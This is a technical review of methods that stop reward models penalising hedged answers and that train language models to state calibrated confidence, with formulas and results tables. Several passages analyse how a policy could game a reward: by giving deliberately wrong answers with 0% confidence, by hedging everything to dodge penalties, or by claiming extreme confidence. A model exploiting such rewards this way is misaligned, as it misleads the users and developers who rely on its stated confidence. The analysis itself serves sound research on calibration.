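When someone has already collected the votes, a statistical correction is cheaper than new training. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied one to a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two models. The usual ranking fits the Bradley–Terry formula with one strength, β, for each model. They added a term for differences in style:

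P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is its estimated effect on votes. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length, so 500 tokens against 520 gives 0.02, while 20 against 40 gives 0.33. Setting z to zero gives an estimate of how often A would beat B if their styles were the same.

Tone could be held fixed by setting z to 1 when only A's answer is hedged, −1 when only B's is, and 0 otherwise. If model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B when neither answer is hedged, but 45% when only A's is, the difference in strength is ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41, and γ is ln(0.45/0.55) − 0.41 ≈ −0.61. If only A's answer is hedged in half the comparisons and neither is in the rest, A wins only 52.5% overall, but its estimated win rate at equal tone is still 60%.

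Controlling for length and formatting changed the real leaderboard noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes a later version that also controlled for emoji counts and five levels of sentiment. Neither version controlled for confidence markers, though Li and colleagues say the method can include word counts or features that a language model extracts.

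Hedges would be harder to control for than headings or bold text because they are related to correctness. As in reward-model training, raters who ignore tone may still vote against hedged answers more often, because more of those answers are wrong. A regression that treated this as tone bias would restore points a model had lost for wrong answers. Adding each answer's correctness to the regression would fix this, but someone would first have to check the answers.

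Comparing answers to the same question removes the part of this link that comes from question difficulty. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) made such comparisons using 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset. Ratings were associated at least as strongly with features such as length, formatting and refusal language as with text measures of the qualities people had said they valued.

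They also found that people who said they valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong in it, but not to answers that scored higher on a text measure of it. A marker count could likewise miss what readers react to, which may be how confident an answer sounds as a whole.

The regression needs a separate term for length because hedges make answers longer. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) fits a logistic regression on one feature and length to the verdicts of AI judges. It estimates how much the chance of winning changes when the feature favours one answer instead of the other, at equal length. Neither regression shows what would happen if someone rewrote the answers, and neither do the attribute weights in *JudgeProfile*, but both regressions work with existing answers and verdicts.

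### Removing a hedging direction

Fein and colleagues' method changes the reward model itself, without retraining it. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The method assumes that hedging moves this activation in roughly the same direction whatever the question. To find the direction, they collected activations for hedged answers (h⁺) and for the same answers without a hedge (h⁻), then took the difference between the averages:

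p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻) / length of that difference

They used 500 questions from each of three test collections and 1,172 from the fourth. For each new answer, they subtracted the part of its activation h that lies along p before calculating the score:

h_new = h − α (p · h) p

The number p · h measures how far the activation h extends in the hedging direction p, and α sets how much of this to remove. Setting α = 1 removes all of it.

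An example with a two-number activation shows the harm this can do. In both versions below, the original scores match those in the table of six answers, with plain Port Vila at 1, hedged Port Vila at −0.2 and plain Luganville at 0.

| | Hedging separate from correctness | Hedging overlaps with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for plain Port Vila | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Activation for plain Luganville | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
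| Hedging direction p | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Lead of plain Port Vila before removal | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lead of Port Vila after removal, in either tone | 1.0 | 0.28 |

In the first column, the score is the first number minus 1.2 times the second. In the second column, the multiplier is 0.75. Removing the hedging direction makes both scorers tone invariant. But where a hedge also lowers the model's estimate of the answer's correctness, removing that direction also removes most of the difference in score between Port Vila and Luganville.

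The method removed nearly all of the average penalty in the real test. Each cell gives the result before and after removal, averaged over the four collections.

| Reward model | Penalty for a hedge, in points | Hedged right beats plain wrong | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 → −3.6 | 40% → 49% | 34% → 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 28% → 60% | 5% → 60% |
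| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 53% → 74% | 13% → 64% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 52% → 75% | 26% → 70% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 46% → 72% | 5% → 60% |

The edited models still responded to tone, often in a useful way. When a model ranked the plain answers correctly, it scored the plain right answer above its hedged version 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and collection, compared with only 13% to 61% when it had ranked a wrong answer first. This pattern is closer to the ordering that Fein and colleagues recommend than to strict tone invariance.

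The edit also overcorrected in some cases, which is not visible in the averages. On MMLU, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 3% of the time before the edit and 83% of the time after it. A preference for hedged wrong answers is harmless by itself, but a swing this large shows that the edit did more than cancel the original effect.

The edit barely changed mean accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was 70.1% both before and after, although the separate results for the five models average 69.8% afterwards. The edit also affected ordinary answers as intended. In 257 cases where it changed a model's preference on the benchmark, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain than the others, with averages of 3.3 and 2.4 on a scale of 1 to 10. The ratings don't show whether that uncertainty was doubt about the answer or part of its content.

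Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but training also depends on how much higher. After the edit, the average lead of better answers over worse ones on RewardBench 2 fell from 10.7 to 7.6 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B, and from 20.2 to 5.2 for another Skywork model. If every gap shrank to a quarter of its size, this would affect training in the same way as quadrupling the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A developer would therefore need to reconsider the strength of that penalty, and test the edit on a trained policy as well as on a benchmark.

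### Removing a preference for confidence labels

Fein and colleagues also applied the method to their "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels. They found one direction for each label, adjusted the three so they didn't overlap, and removed them at different strengths. The table shows how the removal changed the correlation between a reward model's preferred label and whether it identified the right answer.

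| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| OpenAssistant | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Fully removing the label directions more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by almost two-thirds for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had started with the highest correlation. Fein and colleagues suggest that these directions contain both an unjustified preference for high confidence and real information about whether the model recognises the answer. Removing them mostly helps a model with a strong bias, but when a model already uses the labels fairly well, full removal takes away useful information and removal at half strength is safer.

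A low correlation here can occur even when a scorer is perfectly tone-invariant, because such a scorer would give all three labels the same score and have no preferred label to match with correctness. That is acceptable if the developer wants to score correctness alone. If the score should also reward a model for stating high confidence only when it is right, the reward model has to keep some sensitivity to the labels, and the developer needs questions with known answers to find out how much.

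## Rewarding confidence only when it is warranted

A score that ignores tone doesn't penalize hedging, but it gives a model no reason to hedge honestly, because the same answer earns the same score with or without a "maybe". To train a model to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong, developers need a second score that compares stated confidence with correctness. One such score, based on the Brier score, cut a model's calibration error on one set of questions from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. But this method needs questions with known answers, and it trains the model to state its confidence as a number, while users mostly judge confidence from the wording of an answer.

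### Two corrections for reward models

Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models favour high confidence numbers on good and bad answers alike, proposed two corrections. One of them, PPO-M, changes the reward model. They took preference pairs from 12 datasets, added a request for a confidence number, and made two copies of each answer, one with a high number and one with a low number. They then fine-tuned an existing reward model to minimise

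−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The loss falls when the reward model scores high confidence numbers above low ones on chosen answers and low above high on rejected answers. If it scores the high number 1 point above the low one on every answer, the loss is 1.63. If it ignores the numbers, the loss is 1.39, and if it prefers the right number by 1 point each time, the loss is 0.63. This training therefore also penalises a reward model that ignores the numbers, though less than one that always prefers high numbers.

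The loss never compares a chosen answer with a rejected one, so the reward model must already be able to tell them apart. Fine-tuning barely changed its choices between ordinary answers, but it began to give rejected answers higher rewards when they came with low confidence scores.

The other correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. When an answer includes a confidence number, the developer removes the number, scores the rest, and calculates

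r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the answer's score without the confidence number, s is that number on a scale from 0 to 1, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and w sets the strength of the adjustment. Leng and colleagues used w = 2. The table gives the adjusted scores when Δ is 1.

| Score without the number | Policy states 90% | Policy states 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (above average) | 1.9 | 1.1 |
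| 0.5 (below average) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With w = 2, the formula simplifies to r = Δ + 2s(r̂ − Δ), so stated confidence works like the size of a bet. An answer with 0% confidence gets the average score, however good or bad it is. At 100% confidence, the distance between its score and the average doubles.

One weakness of PPO-C is that its average covers answers to all questions. Preference training only determines the differences between scores for answers to the same question, so a reward model may give low scores to every answer on some subject. PPO-C would then train the policy to state low confidence on that subject even when its answers are right.

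Leng and colleagues tested both methods on six datasets. These are averages for Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54% |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54% |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 | 54% |

PPO-M and PPO-C both lowered calibration error and kept the accuracy gained from PPO. For Mistral 7B, calibration error fell from 0.40 with ordinary PPO to 0.33 with PPO-M and 0.35 with PPO-C. But AUROC stayed close to 0.5, so the models became less overconfident in general without getting better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

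The averages also qualify Leng and colleagues' general finding that ordinary PPO raises calibration error. In this format, PPO lowered Llama's error on four of the six datasets, but the rise is clearer for Mistral.

The PPO-M loss worked better when added to DPO. On grade-school maths with written reasoning, Mistral's calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.19, and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72. More DPO on the same data without the confidence terms lowered the error only to 0.35 and raised AUROC only to 0.60.

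### Why the shape of the reward matters

PPO-C's reward is linear in stated confidence, so it favours extreme claims. Suppose an answer scores 1.5 if it is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, Δ is 1, and the policy has a 60% chance of being right. If the policy states confidence s, its average reward is 1 + 0.2s, which is 1.12 if it honestly states 60% and 1.20 if it states 100%. Stating 100% would also give the highest average reward with a 51% chance of being right, and stating 0% would do so with a 49% chance. No intermediate level is ever the best one, although training may stop before the policy reaches an extreme.

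Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this problem with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. With a 60% chance of being right, the policy would earn the following.

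| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If p is the chance of being right and q is the stated confidence, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the policy earns the most by stating its actual chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the policy also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. However, small exaggerations lower the average reward only slightly, by 0.01 for stating 70% when the actual chance is 60%.

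The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a policy could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that adding 1 point for correctness removes this incentive. They also show that the same fix fails with log loss, another common penalty for miscalibration. A policy that is 60% likely to be right and says so would average 0.60 points for correctness minus a log loss of 0.67, or −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier penalty can never exceed 1, whereas log loss has no upper limit.

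Even with the Brier score, correctness must count for enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) writes the reward with an adjustable weight α:

R = αc + (1 − α)(1 − (q − c)²)

Equal weights give the same incentives as RLCR. But if α is 0.25, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.72, less than the 0.75 for a deliberately wrong one.

### What RLCR achieved

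Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. For each question, the model reasoned, gave an answer, analysed its uncertainty and then stated a confidence level. They also tested it on six datasets it had not trained on, covering general knowledge, science, common sense and maths.

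| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

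The reward, rather than the instruction to analyse uncertainty, accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. Adding that instruction to the model trained only for correctness reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09.

A model that stated 62% confidence on every HotpotQA question would have a lower calibration error than RLCR's 0.03, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score would be about 0.24, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's confidence does help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as its AUROC also indicates, but it is far from reliable.

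Damani and colleagues also trained the model on 15,000 maths problems. On maths tests, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with accuracy unchanged at 73%. The separate classifier matched RLCR's calibration and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). However, it requires running a second large model.

Calibration was worse on unfamiliar subjects. When the researchers collected several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the confidence levels for mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes, the reward encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it, so developers still need to test the trained model on new questions.

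### Choosing which answers to trust

Someone who uses confidence to decide which answers to accept needs right answers to rank above wrong ones more than they need accurate percentages. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, measured what share of answers a user could accept, starting with the most confident, while keeping errors among them to 5% or less. On maths tests, the share was 0.8% after maths training with RLCR and 42.4% with their own method, CARE, although both models were right 73.1% of the time.

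Models that use only a few round numbers score poorly on this measure. If a model states 95% confidence on half its answers and 6% of those are wrong, a user whose error limit is below 6% can't accept any of them, because the stated confidence doesn't show which are safest. CARE pools answers to many questions and finds the confidence threshold that would keep errors within a chosen limit. It rewards right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and the reward grows with the distance from the threshold. Additional rewards encourage the model to use a wider range of confidence levels.

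For a fixed threshold, the threshold reward has the same flaw as a linear one, because any answer with a better than even chance of being right earns the most when the model states 100% confidence. CARE relies on the rewards for variety to counteract this. Its confidence numbers can therefore rank answers well without matching the actual chance of being right, and a user who reads "80%" as a probability might be misled. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but also uses confidence levels that the model states during its reasoning.

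### From numbers to words

None of these rewards applies directly to hedges such as "maybe". Another approach checks whether an answer's wording matches the model's confidence. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) estimated that confidence by collecting 20 more answers to the same question and measuring the share that agreed with each claim. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated how decisive each claim's wording was, from 0 to 1. An answer's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and decisiveness.

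For example, if a model names Port Vila in 12 of 20 answers, its confidence is 0.6. The plain statement "The capital is Port Vila" has a decisiveness of about 1, so its faithfulness is about 0.6. If "It's probably Port Vila" gets a decisiveness rating of 0.6, its faithfulness is 1. But a model that wrongly names Luganville all 20 times would also score 1 for "I'm certain it's Luganville", because faithfulness measures whether the wording matches the model's confidence, not whether that confidence is warranted.

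The researchers tested 16 models on ten datasets and averaged faithfulness so that every confidence level counted equally. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 on this measure. When they weren't asked to express uncertainty, the models typically scored around 0.5 or less.

The MetaFaith method uses one language model to write instructions for another. The most effective instructions included examples of hedges and a claim that the model was good at sensing its own uncertainty. The next table shows results for PopQA, a general-knowledge dataset, including a test without that claim.

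| Model | Simple request to express uncertainty | Hedge examples only | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

The model achieved at least half of each improvement without being told that it was good at sensing uncertainty. Human raters preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time. Both sets of answers came from models instructed to express uncertainty, so this result shows that people prefer some ways of expressing doubt to others. It doesn't show that they prefer doubt to a plain statement, so it is consistent with the evidence that raters give hedged answers lower scores.

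### Training with metacognitive feedback

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, turned faithfulness into a training reward. Their models gave a confidence number for each sentence, and the reward combined faithfulness with correctness, calibration and correct formatting. After each answer, the model also predicted what share of its numbers would match its confidence as estimated from repeated sampling. The accuracy of this prediction was

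Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If an answer was more faithful than average, the researchers multiplied the faithfulness part of its training signal by 1 + Z. When the actual share is 0.8, a prediction of 0.6 gives a multiplier of 1.96, and a prediction of 0 gives 1.36. Training therefore favours faithful answers most when the model also predicted its own faithfulness accurately.

They trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets, using a revised version of the faithfulness measure.

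| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Brier score | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Same rewards without the multiplier | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| With the multiplier | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with MetaFaith instructions. The multiplier clearly helped Qwen. For Llama, it made the numbers more faithful but worsened the Brier score, so a developer may have to choose which matters more. The multiplier rewards good self-assessment but also gives faithfulness more weight in training, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

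A separate language model then turned the numbers into hedges and edited the text to read naturally. Faithfulness stayed at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Human raters compared these answers with those from an earlier method that trains models on hedged examples. They preferred the new answers 98% of the time for diversity and naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for suitability to the context. The earlier method tended to repeat the same phrases, which may explain much of this preference. The ratings don't measure whether readers became better at spotting wrong answers.

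### Whether a model's hedges have stable meanings

The editing step would be unnecessary if models already used each hedge for a particular level of confidence. Even if those levels differed from the ones people use, a reader could learn what "perhaps" means from a given model. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested whether models are this consistent, using 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, the researchers averaged the model's confidence, again estimated by repeated sampling, over all the sentences that contained it.

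These averages predicted the model's confidence fairly well on new questions from the same dataset, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.16, but the errors were 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. A reader who learned what "perhaps" means in a model's answers to trivia questions could therefore misread it in answers about maths.

Most models ranked their markers in a similar order across datasets, but this was often because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. When they excluded that marker, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though it didn't fall for Qwen3 1.7B. So for many models, the presence or absence of a hedge conveys more than the choice of hedge.

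MetaFaith's instructions didn't solve this problem, because they made the average confidence levels behind different hedges more alike in all four models tested, even though such instructions bring wording closer to confidence as people understand it. It seems safer to train a model to state a number and then choose the words from a fixed scale than to reward its existing hedges as if they had precise meanings.

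### When there is no answer key

RLCR requires a way to check which answers are right. HotpotQA and maths problems have reference answers, but a request for advice usually doesn't. PPO-M uses raters' choices instead, and PPO-C uses the reward model's score, but neither is a reliable substitute for correctness. Raters may reject a correct answer because it is too short, and PPO-M would still train the reward model to give it a higher score when it is stated with low confidence. Leng and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by keeping only pairs with a large difference in quality, where the datasets had the necessary scores.

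A Brier reward trains the policy to state the probability that the grader will mark its answer right. If the grader rejects one in ten right answers because the wording differs from the reference, a policy that is always right gets the highest average reward by stating 90% confidence. A grader's bias against hedging has a similar effect. GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct answers with hedges, so a policy trained with such a judge would learn to state 74% confidence on hedged answers that were always right. Removing the hedges before grading, as PPO-C does with confidence scores, would avoid this.

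Repeated sampling needs no answer key and works on long answers, but it can't detect an error that the model makes every time. An AI judge could check some of these answers, though it is least reliable on questions it can't answer itself.

### Hedging everything

A policy might respond to a calibration reward by expressing doubt about everything. RLCR discourages this if the policy can tell easy questions from hard ones. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Stating these levels gives an average reward of 0.45, while stating 60% every time gives 0.36. If the policy can't tell the questions apart, 60% is the honest confidence level for all of them, and rewarding honesty alone won't make its stated confidence more informative.

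PPO-C offers less protection. An answer with 0% confidence earns the average score, so a policy can avoid any penalty for a bad answer by expressing complete doubt. Better and worse answers then earn the same score, which removes the incentive to improve them.

Readers may also misunderstand a policy's words even when those words match its confidence exactly. As the trivia games showed, many people rely on answers that include "I believe", and reliance on strengtheners varies between languages. The best AI judge tested in *MetaFaith* gave decisiveness ratings that had a correlation of only about 0.67 with people's. A policy trained on such ratings could learn phrases that the judge rates as doubtful but readers take as confident. Keeping the confidence number separate from the words at least lets a developer change the phrases for a new audience without retraining the policy.

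### Whether a direct right answer should always rank first

Fein and colleagues' ordering ranks a direct right answer highest, even if it was a lucky guess. RLCR's reward gives the same order if 100% confidence counts as direct and 60% as hedged. This doesn't encourage guessing, because the policy can't predict which guesses will be lucky, and it loses more when wrong than it gains when right.

The ordering does not specify the size of the gaps between the scores. Both sets of scores below follow the ordering, but they encourage very different behaviour because their gaps differ.

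| Direct right | Hedged right | Hedged wrong | Direct wrong | Hedging pays when the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 90% |

A policy that is 60% sure should state its answer directly under the first set and hedge under the second. A reward model can therefore pass every test of the ordering and still train an overconfident policy. For hedging to earn more reward whenever the policy is less than 90% sure, the gap in reward between a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong one must be nine times the gap between a direct right answer and a hedged right one.

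A scorer with a measure of the policy's confidence could reasonably reverse the top of the ordering and rank a hedged correct answer above a direct one. If the policy named Port Vila in only 12 of 20 attempts, "probably Port Vila" is more honest than the plain statement, and a faithfulness score ranks it higher. A scorer given only one answer can't make this distinction. The ordering also shouldn't apply when the uncertainty is part of the claim, because removing the hedge then changes the claim.
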